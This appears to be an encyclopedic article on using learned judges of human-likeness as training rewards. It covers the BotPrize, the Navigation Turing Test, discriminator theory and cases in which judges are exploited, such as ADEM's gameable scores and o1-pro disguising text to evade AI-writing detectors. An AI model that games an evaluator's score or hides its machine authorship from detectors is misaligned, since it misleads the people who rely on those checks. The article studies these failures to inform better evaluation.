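# Learned judges of human-likeness as training signals for agents, and how their exploitation is detected

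## What a human-likeness judge is and why agents are trained against one

A human-likeness judge is a model that scores how likely it is that a person produced a given piece of behaviour, such as a chat message or a recording of a character moving through a video game. Researchers build these judges to train agents (programs that play the game or write the messages) to act like people. This training can require thousands of ratings of how human the agent looks, and a model produces them faster and more cheaply than people can. However, the agent learns whatever raises the model's score, which may or may not be human-like behaviour.

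### From the imitation game to game bots

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

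Game designers mostly care about whether a computer-controlled opponent, or bot, seems like a person. Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, adapted Turing's test of machine thinking to judge this instead, and made no claim about thought. He defined "humanness" as the ability to appear human and ran a contest, the 2K BotPrize, in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. In the 2008 final, each of five judges played ten-minute matches against one human and one bot at a time, then rated both opponents on a scale from "not very humanlike bot" to "human". A bot passed if four of the five judges gave it the top rating.

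No bot passed, though two of the five fooled two judges each and a third fooled one. Every human player had a higher average rating than every bot, which reassured Hingston that the test worked, but two of the humans also got the top rating from only two judges. In their comments, judges identified players as bots for getting stuck on a wall or lacking aggression, and they were right every time. Skill misled them because they sometimes refused to believe that a human could be so good, and bot makers often fooled them by programming in deliberate mistakes.

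*Botprize 2010*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the new format introduced that year, in which every human in the match both plays and judges, using a "judging gun" to mark opponents as human or bot. Two years later, two bots shared the prize with humanness ratings of 52 per cent, while the human players averaged 40 per cent, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012). A perfect imitation of the human players would have scored about 40 per cent, lower than the winning bots.

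The Mario AI Championship used spectators instead of players as judges. In *The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship*, Shaker, Togelius and colleagues (2013) showed 73 people pairs of short videos from a clone of Super Mario Bros and asked which player was more human-like. Viewers picked the best bot in 34 of its 68 appearances, an expert human in 27 of 60 and a novice human in 27 of 45. The difference between the bot and the expert was well within chance. Viewers picked a bot trained mainly to finish levels in only 6 of its 65 appearances.

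### Why people cannot do the judging during training

A contest needs only a few verdicts at the end. The 2008 BotPrize final produced only 25 verdicts on bots. During training, however, every update changes the agent, so earlier verdicts describe a version that no longer exists. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) built a judge for movement through a 3D game. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, they call collecting human judgments for every iteration "extremely costly" and, for ordinary machine learning, prohibitive.

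Training an agent can take many more judgments than testing one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained language models to write what a particular human user would write. To test three models in two settings, they recruited 360 people and collected six judgments per item, or 600 per model in each setting and 3,600 in total. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes training runs in which a small language model produces 8,000 outputs and a judge scores each one. The small model imitates a stronger language model rather than a person, but the judgments are counted the same way. With six human judgments per output, one such run would need 48,000, and researchers usually need more than one run to find the right settings.

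### Three kinds of judge

The oldest substitute for the human panel is a set of rules, such as counting how often a bot gets stuck. Experts have to write the rules by hand, and the rules are still coarse. Most current work uses one of the following instead.

- A **fixed discriminator** is a classifier that its makers train on examples of human and agent behaviour and then freeze. Its training needs nobody's opinion of how human anything looks. It uses proxy labels, which simply record who produced each example. Devlin and colleagues chose proxy labels because human opinions were too expensive to collect in bulk, and kept the opinions they had for testing.
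- A **retrained discriminator** starts the same way, but its makers keep updating it on the agent's newest behaviour while the agent trains. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another learns to tell them from real ones. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that when the examples are text, the second network supplies a signal of human-likeness.
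- A **prompted judge** is a general language model with instructions and no training for the task. Wang and colleagues give theirs a user's past messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and ask it to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 which of them the real user wrote.

The prompted judges in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* and in the work of Wang and colleagues stay frozen while the agent trains, so they share the weaknesses of any fixed judge. Unlike a discriminator, which learns to recognise human behaviour from labelled examples of the specific people and agent being compared, a prompted judge relies on its general training and its prompt.

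### What the best possible judge would output

Suppose a judge receives one example $x$ at a time, and humans and the agent each supply half of the examples. Write $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ for how often humans produce $x$ and $p_{\text{agent}}(x)$ for how often the agent does. The probability that a human produced this particular $x$ is then

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x) + p_{\text{agent}}(x)}.$$

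This formula follows from Bayes' rule, with the equal prior probabilities of one half cancelled out. Standard discriminator training leads to the same result. The usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator gave to the correct label, so the average penalty at a given $x$ is proportional to $-p_{\text{human}}(x)\log D - p_{\text{agent}}(x)\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the formula. The ideal score therefore depends only on how common the behaviour is among humans relative to the agent. Something that humans rarely do can still score close to 1 if the agent does it much more rarely.

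The second formula gives the accuracy of the best possible judge. Such a judge answers "human" whenever $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ is the larger of the two and "agent" otherwise, so it is right with probability $\tfrac12\sum_x \max(p_{\text{human}}(x), p_{\text{agent}}(x))$. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Putting that into the sum gives

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{TV}{2}, \qquad TV = \frac12\sum_x \left|p_{\text{human}}(x) - p_{\text{agent}}(x)\right|.$$

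$TV$ is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when humans and the agent show each behaviour equally often, so that even the best judge does no better than chance, and 1 when they have no behaviour in common.

Take an invented game in which a player who reaches a junction does one of three things.

| At the junction | Humans | Agent | Ideal score $D$ |
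|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and looks around | 50% | 20% | 0.71 |
| Runs straight on | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Bumps into the wall | 10% | 40% | 0.20 |

The gaps are 30, 0 and 30 points, so $TV$ is 0.3 and the best judge is right 65 per cent of the time. No judge can do better from a single junction, because humans also bump into walls and this agent sometimes stops to look around. A judge would have more evidence from a longer recording, or from seeing a human and an agent side by side, as Turing's interrogator does.

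In practice, nobody can calculate these probabilities for whole recordings or paragraphs, so a real discriminator estimates their ratio from examples. Its accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on $TV$, apart from sampling error, but no upper bound. If a judge is right only 50 per cent of the time, the imitation may be perfect or the judge may be bad.

The formula also explains the odd result of the 2012 BotPrize, in which the winning bots were rated 52 per cent human and the people 40 per cent. If these ratings are read as the share of "human" marks, someone who took every "human" mark as evidence of a bot would have been right 56 per cent of the time on an even mix of the two. On that reading, the winning bots were still distinguishable from people because they looked more human than people did.

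### Reward and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, an agent produces some behaviour, a reward function assigns it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-reward behaviour more likely. To train an agent to be human-like, one can use a judge's score as the reward, which is then the algorithm's only measure of human-likeness.

Training against a judge is subject to Goodhart's law, which in Gehrmann's wording is that a measure "ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target". In the junction example, stopping to look around has the highest score. If the judge is frozen at the scores in the table, an agent that maximises reward therefore learns to stop at every junction. Its average score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, while humans average 0.58. But its behaviour is now less like humans', because its $TV$ from them has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, and a fresh judge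 could spot it 75 per cent of the time instead of 65. Exploitation, or gaming, means raising the judge's score without becoming harder for people or a fresh judge to tell from a human.

The example needed no defect in the judge. Its scores were exactly right for the agent that existed when its makers froze it.

### Three targets that are easily confused

"Human-like" can mean that a human produced the behaviour, that it looks human to people, or that a given judge scores it as human. Behaviour that meets one of these definitions fails another more often than one might expect.

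A proxy label records only whether a human produced the behaviour, not how human the behaviour looks. Spectators picked the expert Mario player, a human, slightly less often than the best bot. Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues report a starker case in *Assessing Believability*: at the 2010 BotPrize, one human player was rated less human than every bot. By their account, he was playing to excel at the judging.

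How human an agent looks depends on who is watching. Togelius and colleagues expect experienced players to spot bots far more easily than novices, because experienced players know the game and the habits of its bots. They also distinguish believing that a character is alive from believing that a person is controlling it. Only the second belief matters for the contests described here.

A given judge's score is also distinct from human readers' opinion. Wang and colleagues used a second prompted judge, which had played no part in training, to compare their user simulator with a rival rewarded for similarity to the real user's reply. That judge rated their simulator higher on both chat and Reddit discussions. Human readers agreed about chat. On Reddit, they picked the simulator's reply over the real one 50 per cent of the time and the rival's 52 per cent of the time, which was not a significant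 difference. It isn't clear whether the judge or the readers were right about Reddit, since the readers found those threads harder to judge.

A discriminator thus learns from labels of origin, its makers hope that it tracks appearance, and the agent in training receives only the score.

### Who wants human-like agents

Which target matters depends on the use. For game characters, the target is to appear human-like, and Hingston does not much mind how a bot achieves this. Players get frustrated by bots with superhuman aim and can easily exploit predictable ones. Hingston describes an earlier experiment in which players found bots trained on recordings of human play more human-like and more fun. Togelius and colleagues, however, see no clear evidence that human-like characters make games more appealing in general.

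User simulators are language models trained to write what a human user would write to an assistant. Wang and colleagues list uses for them in training assistants, testing personalised systems and social science research. A simulator whose messages all look human, but which gets confused or changes its mind less often than real users do, would give a developer false confidence in the assistant under test. A simulator therefore needs to match the whole spread of human behaviour, and a low $TV$ indicates that it does.

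Makers of companion chatbots want conversation that feels like a person's, which is closer to what the game designers want. Some people who work on AI safety are also drawn to imitation, because they argue that an agent that does only what a person would do should be about as safe as that person.

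## Building a judge from recordings of play: the Navigation Turing Test

Devlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the game studio Ninja Theory wanted a judge that could stand in for people watching a game character. In 2021 they published six classifiers that score recordings of play, along with 60 people's judgments of the same test recordings. The best classifiers were good at telling human players from agents, but none did clearly better than chance at predicting which of two agents people would find more human-like. Training mostly depends on that second kind of comparison.

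### The task and the recordings

The task is to cross a map of about 500 by 320 metres in a modern 3D video game. The player starts on an island off the main map, jumps across, and runs to a target that appears at random in one of 16 places. Human players take about 26 seconds on average. The researchers disabled attacks and special abilities, which left little to judge except movement.

Seven people, some casual gamers and some advanced, supplied 140 recordings. All knew the map well. Devlin and colleagues used 100 recordings from four players to train and tune the classifiers and kept 40 from the other three for testing, so a classifier that had only memorised the first four players' habits would do badly in the test.

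The two agents learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for approaching and reaching the target, a penalty for falling off the map, and a small penalty for every step. The symbolic agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and the target's direction and distance. The hybrid agent also received a coarse depth image, which the researchers expected to make it move more like a person. Both agents learned to reach the target reliably, but nothing in their reward concerned style. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022), a later proposal for evaluating navigation statistically, takes from this work the point that proficiency alone is not enough to measure human-likeness.

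Before the human study, the researchers masked a name tag in the videos, started each video when the character landed on the main map, and cut the last one to three seconds from the human ones. Human players had to end the recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end, whereas an agent's episode stopped once it reached the target. Anyone who noticed the pause could have picked out the humans without looking at how they moved. A classifier could have become highly accurate by detecting the same pause, without measuring how human-like the movement was, and an agent rewarded by that classifier would have learned to stand still.

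### Six classifiers trained on proxy labels

Each classifier outputs $p$, its estimate of the probability that a human produced the behaviour. The label $y$ is 1 if a human player really did produce it and 0 if an agent did. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

the usual logarithmic penalty for discriminators. Confident mistakes are expensive. With natural logarithms, giving an agent's recording a 60 per cent chance of being human costs 0.92, and giving it 99 per cent costs 4.6.

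Using proxy labels spared Devlin and colleagues the expense of collecting opinions for training. However, an agent's recording that would fool most viewers gets the same label as one that would fool nobody, so the classifiers never learn directly that people find the first more convincing.

The researchers also wanted to know what kind of input a judge needs. They expected inputs close to what people see to bring the best agreement with people, but they had only 298 recordings for training and tuning (100 human and 198 from agents), and video is a lot to learn from so few examples. They therefore tried four kinds:

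- the character's position on the map (SYM);
- frames of the game footage (VIS);
- a picture of the whole path from above (TD);
- a "bar code" that squeezes each video frame into a single line and stacks the lines into one image (BC).

The position and video classifiers each come in two versions. The FF version processes each moment separately, and the GRU version processes short sequences in order.

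### What the human assessors chose

The 60 assessors were Microsoft employees who were unfamiliar with the study. Each watched ten pairs of videos side by side and chose the video in each pair that was more likely to show a human player. In six of the pairs, one group of 30 compared a human player with the hybrid agent, while the other group compared a human player with the symbolic agent. In the remaining four pairs, both groups compared the two agents with each other.

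Assessors picked the human player with a mean accuracy of 0.84 against the hybrid agent and 0.77 against the symbolic one. The majority was right on all 12 human-agent pairs.

The two groups agreed less about the agents. The first group chose the hybrid agent over the symbolic one 78 per cent of the time and the second group 62 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Devlin and colleagues doubt that the videos explain it, because they had matched them across the groups. They suggest anchoring or exposure, meaning that what assessors had already watched influenced their later choices. That would fit the design, because the hybrid agent appeared in all ten of the first group's pairs and the symbolic agent in all ten of the second's, and each group chose the agent it saw more often at a higher rate than the other group did.

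Assessors preferred the hybrid agent when they compared the agents directly, but those who saw an agent beside a real player were slightly better at picking out the hybrid than the other agent. Both results can be true because the groups contained different people and watched different videos. Still, they suggest that ranking agents by how often they fool people may give a different order from comparing them directly.

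### Where the classifiers agreed with people

Each classifier answered the same questions as the assessors by scoring both recordings in a pair and choosing the one with the higher score. The researchers trained each design five times on different splits of the data and averaged the results. They also used rank correlation to check whether a classifier was most confident on the pairs where people agreed most. The correlation is 1 if ranking the pairs by classifier confidence and by human agreement gives the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

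| Classifier | Input | Accuracy, human-agent pairs | Rank correlation, human-agent pairs | Accuracy, agent-agent pairs | Rank correlation, agent-agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYM-FF | Single positions | 0.850 | 0.36 | 0.475 | −0.24 |
| SYM-GRU | Sequences of positions | 0.850 | 0.17 | 0.400 | −0.25 |
| VIS-FF | Single video frames | 0.633 | −0.04 | 0.225 | −0.17 |
| VIS-GRU | Sequences of video frames | 0.767 | 0.22 | 0.425 | −0.06 |
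| TD-CNN | Path from above | 0.583 | 0.22 | 0.525 | −0.09 |
| BC-CNN | Bar code of the video | 0.717 | −0.01 | 0.475 | −0.10 |

On the human-agent pairs, the position classifiers were right about ten times out of twelve, and the weakest design seven times. The majority of assessors was always right, so the classifiers' accuracy is the same whether they are compared with the majority or with the true identity of the player. High agreement with people here therefore doesn't show that the classifiers used the same standards as people, because they could have reached the right answers in a different way.

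SYM-FF receives one position at a time, with no speed, camera movement or order, so it can only learn which parts of the map humans occupy more than agents do. It would give a recording the same score if it were played backwards. Devlin and colleagues had not expected the position classifiers to win, because their input so little resembles what people watch. They think the video classifiers probably overfitted, learning accidental details of the training recordings.

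On the agent-agent pairs, only one classifier scored above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and only slightly. VIS-FF chose the video that most people had rejected on about six of the eight pairs. All the rank correlations were negative, but they varied so much between training runs that the sign may mean little.

This failure matters more for training than the success on human-agent pairs, because reinforcement learning compares an agent's attempts with one another. Early in training none of them looks human, and the agent can improve only if the slightly better attempt gets the higher reward. A judge that correctly classifies both attempts as an agent's, but ranks them in an order unrelated to people's judgments, pushes the agent in an arbitrary direction. Using VIS-FF as the reward might well have made the agent look less human to people.

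The evidence for this failure is limited. There were only eight agent-agent pairs, and the assessors' preferences were weaker there, so the right answer was less certain. A classifier with modest skill could have scored 0.5 by chance. But six designs showed no such skill, and Devlin and colleagues describe judging these finer differences as unsolved.

### The advice against using the classifiers as rewards

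Devlin and colleagues did not reward agents with their classifiers, and they recommend against doing so directly because agents can learn to exploit a classifier that stays the same. They did not test this claim themselves but cite two earlier works, which support it in different ways.

Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, argues on conceptual grounds that when an imitator fools a judge, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both. As the imitator improves, the judge has to improve too, or it will be fooled. He thinks people are poorly suited to this, partly because they readily attribute a mind to simple behaviour and partly because their skill at judging eventually stops improving. He proposes machine judges that keep learning during the test and choose each question based on the previous answers. The Navigation Turing Test classifiers are frozen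 and can only observe the agent, not question it. Devlin and colleagues suggest that letting a judge interrogate the agent may be the key to finer distinctions.

The other work, *Adversarial CAPTCHAs* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), supplies experiments, though on a different problem. CAPTCHAs are the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and attackers train classifiers to solve them. The researchers altered the puzzle images so that classifiers would misread them but people could still read them. Five classifiers solved between 84 and 96 per cent of ordinary text puzzles made from handwritten digits, but 0.01 per cent or less of the altered versions. Images designed to defeat one classifier also defeated the others, including types that worked quite differently. Cleaning up the images first restored some of the attackers' success, but never above 39 per cent.

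These results show that a frozen classifier can be accurate on ordinary examples and still be wrong about nearly every example designed to fool it. They are weaker evidence about game agents, because an agent can affect its score only by moving and has to discover what works by trial and error. Shi and colleagues could alter an image directly and calculate how a change would affect the classifier's output. The warning from Devlin and colleagues was a reasonable precaution at the time, but neither source had shown a navigation agent exploiting a judge.

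### An agent that passed without a learned judge

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built a more human-like agent with hand-written rules in *Navigates Like Me*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They watched the two earlier agents swing the camera wildly, bump into walls and sometimes move too slowly, so they added a penalty for each fault to the hybrid agent's design. They also gave the agent finer control over its turns, with 14 actions instead of eight.

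To test the new agent, they recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Each judge assessed six pairs of videos, each pair showing a human player and an agent. An agent passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 0.5. The earlier agents failed again, with the judges' median accuracy at 0.83 for each. The new agent passed, with a median of 0.50 among 92 judges.

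That is a striking result for three penalties and some extra turning angles, but the test was narrower than 92 judges might suggest. All of them watched the same six pairs, so one odd-looking human video would have affected everyone's score. A judge with six pairs can score only in steps of one sixth, which makes the median a coarse measure. The reported interval ran from 0.50 to 0.50. When the researchers repeated the calculation with samples of 50 judges, to match the earlier agents' tests, the interval averaged 0.44 to 0.63, which gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

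Milani and colleagues also sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations by the features they mentioned. The most common were smooth movement, apparent purpose, and sensible responses to the surroundings, such as staying on a path or collecting useful items. Judges mostly associated more of each feature with humans. They mentioned the features in similar proportions whether the agent was the jerky hybrid or the new one, even though jerkiness is a useful clue only if the agent is jerkier than the person.

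Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smoothness about equally often, but accurate judges were more likely to take smooth movement as a sign of a human. Inaccurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. The accurate judges' success depended on how well their beliefs about AI matched the agents of the day, and they could easily become the less accurate group if agents became smoother than people.

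The follow-up's question was ambiguous. Devlin and colleagues had asked which video was more likely to be human. The follow-up asked which "navigates more like a human would in the real world", because the researchers wanted to create convincing characters, not to trick players into thinking a person was in control. In a sample of 53 explanations, only 2 clearly referred to real-world movement, while 11 referred to how people play video games and 40 could have meant either. The two readings can lead to opposite answers. One judge thought that no human would jump from such a height without getting hurt. Another took a brief bump into a wall as a sign of a distracted player, although the researchers had penalised wall collisions.

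Experience with games made no significant difference to accuracy, although earlier studies had linked familiarity with a domain to skill at judging human-likeness in it. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because almost everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter in the full game. They also found that the symbolic agent's videos averaged only 8.3 seconds, compared with 15.3 for the hybrid agent's, which may have given viewers too little evidence to judge. A similar difference in length could help explain why the assessors in the original study were slightly worse at spotting the symbolic agent.

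### Later judges of game behaviour

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) describes a learned judge for the turn-based war game Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift. This judge also uses proxy labels, but it has far more data, with records of 93,195 matches, of which 89,667 had computer players on both sides. The classifier receives up to 250 successive states of a match, each consisting of maps of the battlefield and running totals such as damage dealt, grenades used and harm done to one's own side. Harm to one's own side seems a promising clue, because the researchers once saw the game's AI win by shooting through its own soldier to kill the last enemy, which human players rarely do.

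Their main result is an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for an earlier classifier that used 20 summary figures per match. F1 combines precision (the share of players labelled human who really are) with recall (the share of humans the classifier finds), and here it is averaged over the human and computer classes. For humans, precision was 0.87 and recall 0.81, giving an F1 of about 0.84. The average was higher because the computer players were far more numerous and evidently easy to recognise. The earlier classifier was also trained on only 800 matches, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

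No people judged these matches, so the study doesn't show whether the classifier would agree with human judges. It also doesn't show how the classifier would rank two imperfect agents. Świechowski and Ślęzak nonetheless suggest using such a model to guide development. Designers would start with weak bots, improve them until the model classified them as human, and then retrain the model. This is close to Hernández-Orallo's demand that the judge improve along with the imitator, although here the judge would improve only after it had misclassified the bots.

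Other recent work has gone back to human judges. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) measures how closely its agents' movements match human demonstrations, then checks the result with 19 people, who saw a human and an agent side by side and were asked to pick the human. Training with its method raised the rate at which agents fooled these judges by a reported 15 per cent. The rate also depended heavily on the task, so results from one task are of little use for predicting results on another.

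*CogniPlay* (2025), a work in progress on board games, proposes replacing the human-or-machine verdict with graded ratings. People would rate qualities such as aggressiveness and tactical depth against a human baseline, as well as overall human-likeness. These ratings could show which of two unconvincing agents is closer to a human player. In the Navigation Turing Test, people made that comparison for only eight pairs of videos.

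## Why a judge's verdicts differ from people's

The Navigation Turing Test classifiers distinguished people from agents fairly well, but their rankings of pairs of agents were unrelated to human opinion. Learned judges in robotics and dialogue have made other kinds of error, most of which can occur even when no agent has learned to exploit the judge. Sometimes the human verdict is the wrong one, because people are often poor at recognising other people as human.

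### Irrelevant cues

A discriminator learns whatever separates its human examples from its agent examples, and nothing in its training indicates which differences matter. Devlin and colleagues noticed that the human recordings ended with an irrelevant pause, and trimmed it. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes an irrelevant difference that is much harder to anticipate.

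In one experiment, people steered a simulated robot arm by remote control to record 100 demonstrations of lifting a red block. An agent then learned to imitate them from camera images, with a discriminator's score as its reward. In the first 12 hours of training, its best result was about 165 points out of 200. When researchers added a blue and a green block, which the arm had no reason to touch, the best result fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations, so it could separate human from agent perfectly without using anything the arm did.

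When the researchers started the agent's attempts from block positions copied from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the agent from a person, and the agent did much better. They also recorded 25 new human demonstrations. The discriminator scored the 100 original demonstrations close to 1 and the new ones below 0.5, so it was classifying the new ones as a machine's. In effect, it had learned to label only the original recordings as human.

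This problem gets worse as the agent improves. A discriminator can recognize a clumsy agent by how it moves, but once the agent moves like the demonstrator, the discriminator can stay accurate only by using irrelevant differences. The discriminator here kept learning alongside the agent, but a fixed one would have the same problem if it had been trained on recordings of an already skilled agent.

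Żołna and colleagues left the blocks visible to the discriminator, because it needs to see where the red one is. They took the first ten frames of human and agent recordings, before either had done much. Whenever the discriminator sorted these frames correctly at least half the time, they reversed its training on them, so that it unlearned whatever it was using to tell them apart. An agent trained with this discriminator scored about 180 with the extra blocks in view. The method depends on finding examples that differ only in irrelevant ways. Such examples are easy to find at the start of a robot recording, but it's hard to say which part of a chat message carries no evidence about who wrote it.

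### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) trained a judge, ADEM, on people's ratings rather than proxy labels. ADEM scored replies in Twitter conversations. For the training data, crowdworkers rated 4,104 replies from three dialogue systems and from people, giving each reply one rating from 1 to 5 for appropriateness.

ADEM converts the conversation so far, a real person's reply (the reference) and the reply under test into vectors $c$, $r$ and $\hat r$. It then computes

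$$\text{score} = \frac{c^T M \hat r + r^T N \hat r - \alpha}{\beta},$$

where training sets the matrices $M$ and $N$, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. A reply gets a high score if its vector lines up with those of the conversation and the reference.

On 616 new replies, ADEM's scores correlated at 0.44 with people's ratings, compared with 0.15 for the best measure based on word overlap. When the researchers averaged the scores for each of the four sources of replies, the correlation rose to 0.95. Four points make a weak test, but the rise is expected because averaging cancels errors on single replies. A judge can therefore rank whole systems well and still be unreliable on individual replies, which are what it scores in reinforcement learning.

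Lowe and colleagues also left one source out of the training data at a time and tested ADEM on that source's replies. The correlations with human scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, which they took as a sign that ADEM could handle all but one of the unseen sources. This is a harsh test, because replies from a single source probably vary less in quality, which lowers any correlation. But an agent's replies change with every training update, so the agent is in effect always a new source, and even a correlation of 0.20 would make ADEM a poor guide for training it.

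In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) took real Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average, damaged or replaced them, and gave the judge the resulting replies.

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
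| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM scored a reply with its words in reverse order above the original about half the time. In one conversation, it gave the original reply, "will it rain tonight?", a 2.22 and the reversed version, "? tonight rain it will", a 2.7.

ADEM's verdicts differed from people's partly because it gave nearly everything a score close to 2.75. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed this and blamed the squared-error penalty, which is very large for a wrong extreme score. Sai and colleagues also blame the formula. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a linear function of $\hat r$, so moving the reply's vector in a certain direction always raises the score, whether or not the reply makes sense. They calculated what a high-scoring vector would look like and searched 470,000 real tweets for replies close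 to it. The best of these averaged 3.62, well above the originals. People gave a sample of ADEM's top-scoring replies an average of 1.9.

An input can be unfamiliar to a judge even if nobody has tampered with it. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that measures how a text's unpredictability rises and falls. Human writing full of biomedical terms showed a pattern similar to that of machine text, which suggests that the detector may mislabel human writing more often when it is technical. An agent rewarded by such a detector could lose reward for using the correct technical term.

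### An agent that always does the same thing

In the junction example, the agent that stops every time looks human in any single clip. The best possible judge could still detect it from how often it stops, but a person watching one clip doesn't have that information. Neither does a prompted judge, or a discriminator frozen before the agent began stopping every time.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, measured how much goes unnoticed because of this blind spot. They tested language models of the time on tasks such as writing headlines and chatting, and varied a setting called temperature. At temperature $t$, a model picks each word with a probability proportional to $p^{1/t}$, where $p$ is the word's ordinary probability. At temperatures below 1, the model picks its most likely words more often, so its output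 is safer and more uniform.

For each task, 20 crowdworkers rated each of 100 human and 100 machine sentences for how typical they were. The researchers then tried to identify the machine sentences with two simple classifiers. One used only the average rating. The other also used the probability that the model itself assigned to the sentence, adjusted for length, so it could detect human sentences that the model would almost never write. Their measure, HUSE, is twice the second classifier's error rate. With the best possible classifier it would equal $1 - TV$. Converted to accuracy, the results were:

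| Task and temperature | Ratings only | Ratings and model probability |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 71% | 73.5% |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 54% | 87% |
| Chat, 1.0 | 72% | 72% |
| Chat, 0.7 | 54% | 75.5% |

Lowering the temperature made the model's headlines easier to tell apart from human ones, even though their ratings were almost indistinguishable. In one case, raters gave 4.3 to both a person's headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the model's plainer one about the same sacking. But the model had almost no chance of producing the human version, and no rater could have known that from reading either headline.

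HUSE needs the model's own probabilities and, for good imitations, 20 or more raters per sentence.

Current user simulators show the same weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and lacked realistic frustration, so the assistants being tested succeeded more often with them than with real people. Any one polite, clear message could have come from a person, so a judge that scores messages separately has little basis for a low score. *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, therefore supplements its judges' scores with measures of vocabulary and of the distribution of the text.

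### Prompted judges against detectors and experienced readers

In 2024, a lack of training for the task seriously handicapped prompted judges. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had models of that period write 150 more with the same titles. For the last 30 of these, they gave OpenAI's o1-pro a guide to the signs of machine writing and told it to avoid those signs. These 30 are the "disguised" articles in the table.

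| Judge | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Disguised articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Pangram (trained detector) | 98.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero (trained detector) | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason and given the guide | 78.0% | 10.7% | 3.3% |

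The experienced readers often used language models for writing. They had supplied the clues in the guide, and GPT-4o had the same guide when it judged the disguised articles, so it checked for exactly the signs that o1-pro was avoiding. The readers could still notice new signs, such as too many people with titles like "Dr." and "Prof."

Four other readers, who rarely or never used language models for writing, caught 57 per cent of the machine articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Even so, they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The experienced group is also small, and Russell and colleagues built it by finding one excellent reader and recruiting four more with similar backgrounds. One of the five took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and so caught none of the disguised articles, but the other four outvoted that reader.

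Prompted judges have improved since then. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives a model two dialogues and asks which one took place between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 76 per cent, against 50 for guessing. Turning off Claude's extended reasoning lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) makes the stronger claim that current models can tell from a single text whether its author was a person or an AI. Models have been less accurate on speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models averaged 45 per cent accuracy on spoken dialogues. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent, and people reached 73 per cent. Several of the models classified most of the dialogues as human.

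Identifying the author is also a different skill from rating how human something sounds. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared judges' ratings with people's on 50 samples of everyday conversation. Even after extensive work on the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style. The researchers trained their agent with a far smaller judge, partly because its scores agreed with Claude's and partly because Claude cost too much.

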